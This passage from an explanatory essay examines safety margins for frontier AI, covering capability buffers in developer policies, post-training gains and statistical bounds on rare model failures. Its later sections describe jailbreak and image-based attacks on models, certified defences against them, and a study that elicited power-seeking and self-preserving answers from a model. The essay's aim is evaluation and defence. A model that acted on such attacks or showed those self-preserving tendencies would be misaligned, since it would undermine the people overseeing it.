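In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed an additional kind of trigger (Kaplan 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). Developers would adopt common limits based on measurements such as pretraining loss, which is how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. A developer would not cross a limit until it had become good enough at understanding and monitoring its models.

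| Policy | What triggers action | Testing interval | Stated size of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | Warning-sign tests | Fourfold effective compute, or 3 months | Sixfold |
| Anthropic, 2024 | No convincing case that the model is far from danger | Fourfold effective compute, or 6 months | None |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Judgement in a Risk Report | Reports every 3 to 6 months | None |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Alert threshold | Regular, with no fixed multiple | Enough to last until the next test |
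| OpenAI, 2025 | Indicator threshold, then expert tests | Before major releases | None |

### Gains after training

Users can make a model more capable without changing its parameters by giving it a web browser, writing better instructions, or having it try a task ten times and keeping the best attempt. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) surveys published results on these and other "post-training enhancements", including further training that costs little compared with the original run.

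Davidson and colleagues compared these methods by their compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which training compute would have to increase to produce the same improvement. For example, if a search tool raises a model's score from 40% to 50%, and the model would need five times the training compute to score 50% without the tool, the gain is 5. Most of the enhancements they surveyed had gains above 5, and some had gains above 20. The fine-tuning these enhancements required typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

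A single such gain could nearly use up a sixfold buffer. However, most of these methods helped with particular kinds of task, and a tool that improves arithmetic may not help with virology. The gains are also measured against a model without the enhancement. If testers already give the model good tools and instructions, only methods invented later reduce the buffer. Anthropic's 2023 policy reflected this by counting a model as dangerous if known techniques could make it so for under 1% of its training cost.

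*Measuring the impact of post-training enhancements* (METR, 2024) tested agents built on several OpenAI models with METR's suite of autonomous tasks and compared their success rates. OpenAI's post-training work on GPT-4 had raised the agent's score by 26 percentage points, roughly as much as the step from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4. METR's own changes to the agent's prompts and tools added about 8 points, which was not statistically significant.

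Those models are long out of date, but the contrast is still useful. A few weeks of work by outsiders added little, while the developer, which could keep training the model, added a lot. A developer worried about ordinary users may therefore need a smaller margin than one worried about thieves who could train a stolen copy further.

Later figures point to larger gains from post-training. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reports them in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), drawing on Kaplan's essay. OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 had almost the same pretraining loss, between 0.902 and 0.904, but scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch index. The difference came mostly from reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. GPT-4.5 had a much lower loss of 0.876, but scored only 137.

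Testers can also underestimate a model on the day they test it. Anthropic found in its 2024 review that some of its evaluations had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several answers. It thought the resulting error was probably small. Apollo Research's *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) predicted that, at the start of 2026, agents would solve 54% of a set of real programming problems with low elicitation effort and 87% with high effort. The gap is only a forecast, but it suggests how much a score can depend on the testers' effort.

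The error may be growing. Tillman (2026) argues in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* that some models keep improving as they use more computation on a task, well beyond the most they ever used per task in training. Suppose testers spend $10 per attempt and the score is still rising. An attacker who spends $1,000 will get a more capable system than the one the testers measured. Testers can look for the level of spending at which the score stops rising, but if they don't reach it within their budget, their highest score is not an upper bound.

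### Is sixfold enough?

A buffer has to cover three things at once. The model may grow between tests, somebody may find ways to get more out of it after the last test, and the tests may have underestimated it from the start. If each is a factor on the scale of effective compute, the factors multiply:

buffer needed = growth between tests × later post-training gain × measurement error

Under the 2023 policy, effective compute could grow by up to a factor of 4 between tests. With a buffer of 6, this left a factor of 6 ÷ 4 = 1.5 for everything else, including any training that continued while testers worked. A single later enhancement with a compute-equivalent gain of 5 would have required a buffer of 4 × 5 = 20.

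*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a developer that kept its training compute constant would use up a sixfold buffer in 12 months. If its training compute also grew fourfold a year, the buffer would last less than seven months.

The next table combines this growth rate with two sets of assumptions. The cautious set assumes that testers elicit the model's abilities well, so later gains and measurement error are each a factor of 1.5. The pessimistic set uses a factor of 5 for later gains and 2 for error. These figures are illustrative, apart from the 5, which is at the low end of the gains from most enhancements in the 2023 survey. The rows with calendar intervals assume constant training compute.

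| Testing interval | Growth between tests | Buffer needed, good elicitation | Buffer needed, poor elicitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every fourfold rise | 4 | 9 | 40 |
| Every 6 months | 2.4 | 5.5 | 24 |
| Every 3 months | 1.6 | 3.5 | 16 |

A sixfold margin is enough only with good elicitation and tests at least every six months or so. With poor elicitation, even constant testing would require a tenfold margin, because testing more often reduces only the first factor. Multiplying pessimistic values overstates the required margin somewhat, since they will seldom all occur together. Even so, the table supports Anthropic's decision to give its testers more time, provided they used it to improve elicitation. Lengthening the interval between tests from three months to six raises the first factor by about half, while improving elicitation from poor to good cuts the product of the other two from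 10 to 2.25.

The calculation also assumes that effective compute tracks danger, and Kaplan's figures cast doubt on that. According to 机器之心, he writes that algorithmic progress has dominated recent growth in capability. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, adds that the company trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, the threshold for frontier models in California's and New York's AI laws. Since June 2026, Anthropic has asked for a threshold of 10²⁵. If algorithmic progress is sixfold a year, this tenfold reduction would make up for about 15 months of it.

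Anthropic's 2023 policy proposed estimating effective compute by tracking how capabilities scale, for example through loss on a test set. By that measure, effective compute grew very little between GPT-4o and o3, so the requirement to test after a fourfold increase would not have applied, and only the time-based requirement would have prompted a new test. A limit on loss would also have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, although o3 was the more capable model.

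Kaplan thinks loss is excellent for research and forecasting but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit. It doesn't measure the gains from reinforcement learning, and a developer could make the figure look worse at almost no commercial cost. A limit on pretraining might also lead developers to build smaller models with much more reinforcement learning, which he thinks could be more dangerous. He would keep loss as an early warning and combine it with tests of the finished model, including how much it speeds up AI research.

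Progress has not been steady either. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that the log perplexity of OpenAI's models, a form of pretraining loss, has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025. 机器之心 notes that capability scores have not accelerated nearly as much. Still, Anthropic's unreleased models rose 10.5 points on its internal index between August and November, from 175.8 to 186.3, which is almost half the gap between GPT-4o and o3. A developer that set its buffer from the average pace of earlier years would have set it too small.

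A multiplier is least helpful if an ability appears suddenly. In 2024 Anthropic justified its rough predictions on the grounds that progress was smooth. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* lists as a limitation of its analysis that relevant capabilities "might change suddenly with scale". If such a sudden change lies between the alert level and the next test, the size of the buffer doesn't show how close the model is to it.

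### Waiting periods as margins in time

A developer can also create a margin by delaying the use of a new model. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced an experiment of this kind in November 2026. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make later models more capable. The company also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure its model weights and improve its alignment work.

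A waiting period can be set without knowing how far a model is from a dangerous level. It gives testers time with the finished model and slows the cycle in which each model helps build a stronger one. The delay is modest, though. If efficiency grows sixfold a year, it grows about 7% in 14 days and about 56% in 90 days.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) lists speed limits on self-improvement among five principles for legislation and suggests starting with a waiting period of 60 to 90 days. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) estimates that applying this period to every improvement would delay full automation of AI research by about two months. A 14-day period would delay it by about two weeks, and the six-week postponement of pretraining would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. These estimates are medians from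 a model with very wide uncertainty. Lifland supports waiting periods but thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, probably with international agreement.

### The safety margin in the EU Code of Practice

The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) requires a safety margin but doesn't set its size. The code is voluntary, and developers can follow it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed it. Its safety and security chapter covers "systemic risks", such as help with weapons of mass destruction or loss of control over a model.

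Measure 4.1 requires a signatory to define in advance what level of each risk it will accept. It normally does this with measurable tiers based on the model's capabilities, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. The signatory then has to apply a safety margin that suits the risk and allows for limitations, changes and uncertainties in three areas:

- the sources of risk, for example if the model's abilities improve after the assessment
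- the assessment itself, for example if testers elicited too little, or if similar assessments have been inaccurate in the past
- the safeguards, for example if users get round them or switch them off

The first two areas correspond to the three factors in the calculation above. The third is about capacity. A buffer on capability alone leaves capacity out, even though a published attack can suddenly reduce it. The reference to past accuracy resembles JASON's proposal to count how often weapons tests had surprised the experts. A developer could do the same by recording its forecast before each test and comparing it with the result.

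Under Measure 7.2, a signatory's report to the EU's AI Office on each model must explain why the risks are acceptable and detail the margins used. It must also describe the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would stop holding. This is close to stating a design load, since the regulator can see which conditions the justification does not cover.

The public can see little of how signatories apply these measures, because the full reports go to the AI Office and the Code requires published summaries only where they are needed to assess or reduce the risks. Company policies are an imperfect substitute. Anthropic states that it handles legal requirements that differ from its Responsible Scaling Policy in separate documents, so its reports to the AI Office may include a number even though the policy doesn't. In the policy, Anthropic addresses all three areas by looking ahead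 to how its models' risks may change, trying to elicit their abilities fully, and assessing its safeguards, but it doesn't combine these into a margin of any stated size.

A regulator without a standard number has to judge each argument separately. Lifland, discussing a proposed US power to block dangerous models, expects contested judgement calls to be unavoidable given the current science of risk assessment. He still prefers to leave those calls to a government than to companies, which would be weighing risks to the public against benefits to themselves. The same reasoning applies to the AI Office, but it can question a margin only if the signatory has described it clearly enough.

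### Should the margin have a number?

A numerical margin can make developers seem to know more than they do. For part of the short time it was in force, Anthropic's sixfold buffer was a target that some of the company's tests had not been designed to meet, but readers of the policy could easily have taken it for a measured distance. A fixed number can also lead developers to put their effort in the wrong place, as Anthropic found when meeting its three-month deadline took time away from better testing.

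A rule without a number can adapt to poor data better than a fixed factor can. The toxicologists' factor of 10 between species stays the same however poor the data are, but a developer that adds safeguards whenever it cannot rule out a dangerous ability will add them earlier if its tests are worse. The toxicologists' benchmark dose method also gives more cautious results when the data are worse. With Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent, developers added safeguards to their own disadvantage, before they had evidence that the danger was real.

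Critics reply that a margin without a number can shrink without anyone noticing. In *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy Update Makes a Step Backwards* (2024), the French non-profit SaferAI similarly objected that Anthropic had replaced precise commitments with more qualitative ones, which outsiders cannot check as easily. A developer under pressure to release a model can then lower its standard of proof a little each time without any single decision looking like a breach.

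"Cannot rule out" also becomes a weaker guide as models improve. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, it concluded that the model had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research. But it warned that ruling out a crossing was getting harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* notes that the main developers justify releases partly by upper bounds on risk, which existing benchmarks can no longer provide. Once a model solves nearly every task in a test, its score gives no upper bound on its ability. The developer must then treat every new model as dangerous or rely more on judgement.

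Outside review helps only partly. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on unusually close access to the company. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations.

Whether a model crosses a threshold could depend on how much of a research speedup is attributed to AI. Anthropic's threshold for AI research is a model that could fit two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, reports that METR attributed 80% of the past year's acceleration to AI. He puts the share below 50%, because Anthropic probably also expanded the computing power available for experiments. Suppose that research ran at 2.5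 times the old pace, an increase of 1.5 times that pace. If AI accounted for 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised the pace to 2.2 times the old one, above the threshold of 2. At 50%, AI alone would have raised it to 1.75 times, below the threshold.

The critics are right that numbers make a margin easier to check, but a single fixed multiple is a poor choice when growth rates and elicitation methods change within months. A developer could instead publish a range for each of the three factors and continue to act whenever it cannot rule out danger. It could check the range for growth at the next test, and the range for measurement error whenever better elicitation raised an old model's score. Later post-training gains would be the hardest to bound, because they depend partly on methods not yet invented. If that range were very wide, the developer would have more reason to rely on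 safeguards that still work when a model is more capable than its tests suggested.

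## Margins on how often a model misbehaves

A failure rate has a true zero, so evaluators can put a safety factor on it without the problem of units that affects benchmark scores and time horizons. If a pharmacy can tolerate one wrong label in 1,000, and tests show that a model gets at most one in 5,000 wrong, the safety factor is 5. That upper limit is hard to justify because testers see only a sample of what the model will do.

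Evaluators can count the failures in a sample of a model's outputs, or extrapolate from the sample to failures too rare to appear in it. They can also add noise to an input to measure how much it can change before the model's answer changes, or use held-out data to set a threshold for accepting the model's output. All four methods use only inputs and outputs, so they directly test whether a margin requires mechanistic understanding of the model.

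### Counting clean tests

Suppose a model fails on a share p of its uses, and testers draw n uses independently and at random. The chance that they see no failure at all is (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers who get a clean result can rule out every value of p for which that chance is below 5%. The boundary is the value for which (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, and because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, it works out for large n as

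upper bound on p ≈ 3 ÷ n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) credits the classic discussion to Hanley and Lippman-Hand, who stressed in 1983 that seeing no events does not show that the risk is zero. Doctors use the rule for complications that have not yet occurred in a trial.

| Clean tests | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this still allows in 100 million uses |
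|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 1 million |
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 30,000 |
| 100,000 | 3 in 100,000 | 3,000 |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | 100 |

The true failure rate may be far lower, or zero, but 10,000 clean tests cannot show that. The calculation still works if a few tests fail. The upper bound is about 4.7 ÷ n with one failure in n tests, and about 6.3 ÷ n with two.

The derivation uses no information about how the model works. Structural engineers can check the Eurocode target for ordinary buildings, one failure in 14,000 over 50 years, only by extrapolation, but an evaluator can show the same rate for a model that answers short questions by running 42,000 tests.

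The tests must be independent, and repeating questions can easily make them dependent. Suppose the 10,000 tests are really 100 questions asked 100 times each. If failure depends mostly on the question, as METR found for many of GPT-5's tasks, the testers have something closer to 100 tests, and the bound is near 3% instead of 0.03%. But asking each question only once can miss failures that occur in a small share of the answers to that question. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave 313 harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. With one answer per request, 1.6% of the requests got a harmful answer, but with 10,000 answers per request, 74% got at least one. Using a method that needs access to the model's internals, they also found that harmless-looking changes of wording could shift the chance of a harmful answer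 by several orders of magnitude.

The bound on the failure rate also depends on how accurately failures are scored. If a grading program detects only 60% of failures, n tests with no detected failures give a bound of 5 ÷ n instead of 3 ÷ n. A developer can also spoil the sample by fixing each failure it finds and running the same tests again. The second run will probably be clean, but the tests are no longer a random sample of the model's uses.

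A clean result is much weaker evidence that a model has improved. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, considers a model whose harm rate is either 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 2,000. On a benchmark of 520 prompts, the model would give no harmful answers 59% of the time at the higher rate and 77% of the time at the lower rate. A clean result therefore multiplies the odds in favour of the higher rate by 0.77, which hardly changes them. If the possible rates are instead 1 in 100 and 1 in 200, the same result cuts the odds by a factor of nearly 14, so benchmarks of this size are useful mainly for measuring common harms.

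Testers can learn more from each trial by making the model more likely to misbehave. In one of Kaur's illustrations, a team of experts trying to provoke harmful answers would succeed in 90% of attempts against an unsafe model but in only 10% against a safe one. A single unsuccessful attempt then cuts the odds that the model is unsafe by a factor of 9. In the example with rates of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000, the same reduction would take about 4,400 prompts without any misbehaviour. But a team that succeeds in 90% of attempts against both kinds of model learns nothing from an unsuccessful one, so the team has to know both percentages. It can only estimate them by practising on models whose safety it already knows.

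### Forecasting failures too rare to see

An engineer designing a flood wall may have to estimate the flood expected once in 100 years from 40 years of river records. Engineers commonly take the highest flow in each year and fit a Gumbel distribution, one of three shapes that the largest values in big samples tend towards under fairly general conditions. Suppose the fit gives 725 cubic metres per second for the flood expected once in 10 years and 960 for the one expected once in 100. On a Gumbel curve, each further tenfold increase in the interval adds nearly the same amount, so the flood expected once in 1,000 years is about 1,190 cubic metres per second.

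Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, apply the same theory to language models, with queries in place of years. A query's "elicitation probability" is the chance that the model shows a given behaviour when it answers that query. A tester who takes one answer sees only a yes or a no, but the probability can be tiny and still measurable, so queries that have never caused a failure still carry information. The method has five steps:

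1. Draw some hundreds of queries from the same source as the queries the model will receive in use.
2. Estimate the elicitation probability p of each one.
3. Convert each p into a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
4. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line that relates the score to the logarithm of the share of queries scoring at least that high.
5. Extend the line to find the score of the worst query in 10,000 or 100,000, and convert it back into a probability.

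A straight line in these units means that −ln p shrinks by a constant factor with each tenfold increase in queries. For example, suppose the worst query in 100 has an elicitation probability of one in a million, and the worst in 1,000 has one in 10,000. Then −ln p has fallen by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. It falls by a third again to 6.1 for the worst query in 10,000, a probability of 1 in 460, and then to 4.1 for the worst in 100,000, a probability of 1 in 60. A tester who had seen only the first 1,000 queries could easily have thought the model safe.

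For their main experiment, Jones and colleagues chose 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances and had a language model write 100,000 queries asking how to make each one. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their two base models. They fitted the line on 100 to 1,000 queries and compared its predictions with the results on separate sets of 10,000 to 90,000 queries, and up to 500,000 for one measure. To save computation, they mostly measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, or of a key word within it, instead of judging whole answers. For comparison, they also fitted a lognormal curve to all of the same data instead of only its tail. The table converts their average errors from powers of ten into factors.

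| What they forecast | Typical error, Gumbel tail | Typical error, lognormal |
|---|---|---|
| Elicitation probability of the worst query | 50 times | 250 times |
| Share of queries above a set probability | 6 to 7 times | 2,000 to 11,000 times |
| Chance of at least one failure, from 1,000 queries | 20 times | 300 times |

The forecasts for the worst query were within a factor of 10 of the truth 72% of the time, but the average error was a factor of 50, so some of the other forecasts must have missed by much more. The Gumbel forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, and the lognormal forecasts were too low in 72%. When forecasting from 900 queries to 90,000, the Gumbel method came within a factor of 10 in 86% of cases.

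Two smaller experiments came closer to real use. With Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues drew at least 100 full answers to each of 10,000 queries and checked them for the key word. The typical error for the worst query fell to a factor of about 1.5, and they correctly predicted in 75% of cases whether any query would bring out the behaviour more than half the time. They also wrote 100,000 sets of standing instructions for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, like those a company might write to adapt a model to sales or medicine. They looked for instructions that made the model choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions. The typical error was again a factor of about 1.5 on questions where the evaluation had not yet found such instructions. They acknowledge that multiple-choice answers may be weak evidence of what a model does when it acts freely.

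These results are a track record rather than a guarantee, and the forecasts come without confidence intervals. The gap between the two columns is another case of distribution arbitrariness. The extrapolation is also much longer than the engineer's. Estimating a 100-year flood from forty years of river records means extrapolating by a factor of 2.5. Jones and colleagues tested extrapolation by up to about 1,000 times, and going from 1,000 test queries to a billion in use would be a factor of a million. However, they can generate 100,000 queries to check a forecast, while the engineer has to wait years for more river records. A developer could run the same check on its own model and behaviour before extrapolating beyond the range it has tested.

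The forecast matters even when the worst query looks harmless. If each of 100,000 queries has a one-in-a-million chance of triggering a behaviour, the chance that at least one does is nearly 10%.

All of this depends on test queries and later queries coming from the same source, which Jones and colleagues assume throughout. They suggest drawing test queries from past use or a small public trial, but note that this does not cover users who change their approach in response to the model.

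### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing gives a margin around a single input, a distance within which the answer provably cannot change, whereas counting and forecasting describe a whole population of inputs. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, developed the exact version for image classifiers, which assign a picture to a category. These classifiers are often fragile, and deliberate changes too small for people to see can make one mistake a panda for a gibbon.

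The method replaces the classifier with a vote. The user makes many copies of the picture, adds random noise from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ to every pixel value, and runs the classifier on each copy. The answer that comes up most often becomes the answer of the new, "smoothed" classifier. If p is a lower bound on the chance that a noisy copy gets this top answer, and p is above one half, then the vote stays the same for every picture within a distance of

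radius = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the Φ that gave failure probabilities for beams, so Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33, the point on a standard bell curve with 99% of the area to its left. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, the radius is 0.5 × 2.33, or about 1.16. Distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values, where 0 is black and 1 is white.

Cohen and colleagues prove the radius by working out the worst case. The noisy copies of the original picture form a cloud, and the classifier gives the top answer on at least 99% of it. An attacker who changes the picture shifts the cloud. Among classifiers that meet the 99% condition, the shift most harms one with a flat boundary across the attacker's path and all of the remaining 1% on the far side. For that classifier, a shift of distance d lowers the top answer's share to Φ(2.33 − d/σ). The share is 91% at d = 0.5, 63% at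 1.0, and 50%, a tied vote, at 1.16. Every other classifier that meets the condition does at least as well, so the radius holds for all of them, including networks with hundreds of millions of parameters that nobody can analyse.

The radius is in effect σ multiplied by the reliability index β, which measures the distance to a boundary in standard deviations. But β for a beam depends on a model of the loads and materials, whereas the user of a smoothed classifier chooses the noise and knows its distribution exactly, so there is no arbitrary choice of curve.

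The user still has to estimate p by counting, so the number of noisy copies limits the radius they can establish. If 688 copies all get the same answer, p is at least 0.99 with 99.9% confidence, and the radius for σ = 0.5 is 1.16. If 100,000 copies all agree, the radius is about 1.9, and with a million it is about 2.2. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 copies of each picture, which took 110 seconds per picture on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. More noise gives a larger radius for the same p, but it also makes the pictures harder to recognise, which lowers p.

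They measured the share of pictures that the smoothed classifier got right with a certified radius of at least a given size. On ImageNet it was 49% at a radius of 0.5, 37% at 1.0 and 12% at 3.0. *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2022) added a step to clean the noise off each copy before classifying it, which raised the figure at 0.5 to 71.1% on 1,000 pictures. In *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) trained the classifier to cope with mistakes in the cleaning and reached 74% at 0.5, 64% at 1.0 and 29% at 3.0. They used only 100 pictures, so the sampling error is around four percentage points. In their comparison, the 2022 method reached 68% at 0.5.

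A certificate shows that the vote stays the same, which is useful only if the vote was right to begin with. It also applies only to the smoothed classifier, so anyone who certifies the vote and then uses the original classifier to save time has no guarantee.

The main weakness is the way distance is measured. Cohen and colleagues explain that a radius of 1.0 allows 100 pixels to change by 25 brightness steps each, out of 255, or 1,000 pixels to change by 8 steps each. A radius of 1.16 spread evenly over a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels allows a change of less than one step everywhere. If that picture is a scanned invoice, mostly white, dimming it by 1% moves it a distance of nearly 4, and nobody would notice. Erasing a decimal point four pixels in size moves it only about 3.5, but could multiply the amount due by 100. The harmless change is the larger one, so a margin in pixel values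 does not measure how close a picture is to a change in meaning.

### Smoothing for language models

The problem is worse for text because a language model reads tokens, which are words or parts of words, and nobody can add 0.5 to a word. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) points out that normally distributed noise has no clear meaning for tokens. For this reason, Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Red-Teaming*, use a model's internal activations instead. Researchers who work only with inputs and outputs use other kinds of noise, such as hiding or replacing tokens at random, and measure distance by the number of tokens changed.

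Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, certify detectors of harmful requests. In one version, they make noisy copies of a request by hiding each token with a probability of 10%. If an attacker changes two tokens of a harmful request, both are hidden in 1% of the copies, and these copies look exactly like noisy copies of the original. A detector that always recognises the original under noise must therefore flag at least 1% of the copies. If the attacker changes d tokens, the guaranteed share is 0.1 to the power d.

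This guarantee shrinks so fast that the detector needs a very low threshold. It blocks a request when the average alarm score over the noisy copies reaches 0.0046%, a level Chen and colleagues chose by testing harmless prompts. Even a perfect detector could then certify at most four changed tokens, because five would leave a guaranteed share of 0.001%, below the threshold. With a threshold of 50% it could certify none, and in their check the average radius dropped to zero once they raised the threshold to 10%.

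On 50 harmful requests, with a million noisy copies of each, a detector built on OpenAI's GPT-4o had an average certified radius of 2.00 tokens when the noise hid tokens and 2.02 when it replaced them. A much larger radius would make no sense. Chen and colleagues estimated by hand how many tokens anyone could change in each request and still be certain it was harmful, and the average was 2.12. For example, "How do I kill a python process" is a routine question about computers, but removing its last word makes it a question about a snake. The certificate does not cover a harmful request that has been completely reworded, so that every token differs but it still asks for the same thing.

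Some certificates for language models also rest on assumptions about attacks. SmoothLLM, an early defence, randomly changes characters in copies of a prompt and takes a majority vote over the model's responses. Its original guarantee assumed that an attack always fails once a fixed number of its characters have changed. According to *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025), this rarely holds in practice, because the success rate of real attacks falls exponentially instead of dropping to zero. The paper assumes only that attacks fail with at least a stated probability, and derives a new guarantee from measured success rates. This guarantee is more realistic, but unlike Cohen and colleagues' theorem, it depends on which attacks have been measured.

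The original theorem carries over to models that read pictures as well as text. Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, keep the text of a harmful request fixed, add noise to the picture, and have a second language model label each reply harmful or harmless. If most replies are harmless, the usual formula gives a radius within which no change to the picture can make most of them harmful. They tested this on LLaVA 1.6, an open model, against a known attack hidden in the picture. The average radius was similar to that for image classifiers, and 100 noisy copies gave about half the radius that 10,000 did. The method could not certify some requests because the model mostly gave harmful replies even without an attack. The guarantee does not cover attacks that change the words instead of the picture, and Seferis and colleagues describe finding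 a suitable kind of noise for text as an open problem.

### Conformal calibration

Conformal calibration starts from a score that a model already produces and finds the threshold that gives a chosen error rate. Suppose a developer has a filter that scores requests from 0 to 100 for harmfulness, and wants it to miss no more than 1% of harmful requests. The developer does the following:

1. Collect n harmful requests that played no part in building the filter.
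2. Score them and sort the scores from lowest to highest.
3. Multiply n + 1 by the tolerated miss rate and round down to get a whole number k.
4. Set the threshold at the k-th lowest score, and block every new request that scores at least that much.

With 999 requests and a rate of 1%, k is 10. If the next harmful request comes from the same source as the other 999, its score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking. The filter misses it only if its score lands in one of the ten lowest places, and the chance of that is 10 in 1,000, or 1%. The same argument works for any number of requests. With fewer than 99, however, k rounds down to zero, and the developer can promise a miss rate of 1% only by blocking everything.

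The promised miss rate stays the same whether the filter is good or poor. A poor filter gives many harmful requests low scores, so its threshold ends up low and it also blocks many harmless requests.

The 1% is an average over all the sets of requests that the developer might have collected. With any one set, the filter's real miss rate can be higher. With 999 requests, it will usually lie between about 0.5% and 1.6%. With 99 requests, it has a 37% chance of exceeding 1%, and the 95% upper bound is 3%, which is the rule of three again. A developer who wants confidence in the particular threshold it will use has to replace the average with an upper bound.

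Recent work on language models does this for question answering. *COIN* (2025) describes a system that answers only when its uncertainty is below a threshold. To decide which thresholds are acceptable, it calculates an upper confidence bound on the failure rate among the calibration questions answered at each threshold. The bound comes from either the exact binomial calculation, which gives the rule of three when there are no failures, or a simpler, looser formula. In a simulation in *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification* (2026), with a true error rate of 10% and 200 examples, the exact method gave an average upper bound of 14.3% and the looser one 18.7%. Both are valid, but a developer using the looser bound would have to decline more questions.

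Skipping the bound is a serious mistake when data are few. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) audited models that sort inputs into fixed categories, such as 59 possible purposes of a request. It randomly split 2,000 items into calibration and test data 1,000 times. With 250 calibration items and a target of 99% accuracy, a rule that relied on the measured accuracy without a bound missed the target in 50 to 65% of the splits. Every rule that used a bound returned no threshold. This was correct, because a model with exactly 99% accuracy has an 8% chance of getting 250 items in a row right, so even a perfect record would not give 95% confidence that the target was met.

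Trying many thresholds and keeping the best also requires more test examples, since one of them may look good by luck. *ShiftGuard* (2026), on image classification, allows for this by dividing a permitted 5% chance of wrongly certifying a rule equally among 315 candidate rules. It then needs 171 accepted examples without a mistake to certify an error rate below 5%, while a developer who had fixed a single rule in advance would need 59.

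The guarantee covers all requests together and can hide large differences between groups. Suppose 3% of harmful requests are in one language, and the filter misses 20% of those. The filter can still meet its overall guarantee of 1% if it misses only 0.4% of the rest. The developer can calibrate each language separately, but then needs enough examples in each. In *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, setting separate thresholds for the 59 purposes left about 17 calibration items for each. The rule without a bound failed to meet its guarantee in 34 to 85% of the splits, and the rule with a bound accepted nothing.

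The guarantee holds only if the new request is exchangeable with the calibration data, which means that shuffling them all together would not change the probabilities. Requests drawn at random from one month's traffic are exchangeable with each other, but not with next year's requests if people have started asking for different things. The developer also breaks exchangeability if it retrains the filter without recalibrating it. *ShiftGuard* states that its bounds give no guarantee under arbitrary distribution shift, which is also true of the other methods based on random samples.

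### Valid margins without mechanistic understanding

| Method | What goes in | What follows | Where it stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting | n independent random tests, all clean | Failure rate at most 3 ÷ n, with 95% confidence | Inputs from another source, and rates far below 1 in n |
| Extreme value forecast | Elicitation probabilities of 100 to 1,000 queries | An estimate of the worst case among up to about 1,000 times as many | No stated confidence, and no protection if the tail has another shape |
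| Randomized smoothing | One input and many noisy copies of it | The majority answer stays the same within a radius, with a chosen confidence | Larger changes, and changes that the distance does not measure |
| Conformal calibration | Held-out examples and a score | Average error rate on new examples no higher than the chosen one | Examples that are not exchangeable, and single groups |

Counting, smoothing and conformal calibration rest on theorems that hold for any model, so they can provide valid margins even when nobody understands the model's internals. Extreme value forecasts depend on an assumption about the tail, which testers can check against larger samples but cannot prove for the range they care about most.

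These methods avoid some of the conditions that a rope's safety factor has to meet. Testers who sample real use at random get representative specimens by design. If they make no claims about inputs from elsewhere, they also don't need behaviour to change gradually beyond the tested range. But they still have to recognise failures. If a model writes a program with a hidden flaw and the grader passes it, the program counts as a success, and a larger sample won't correct this kind of error.

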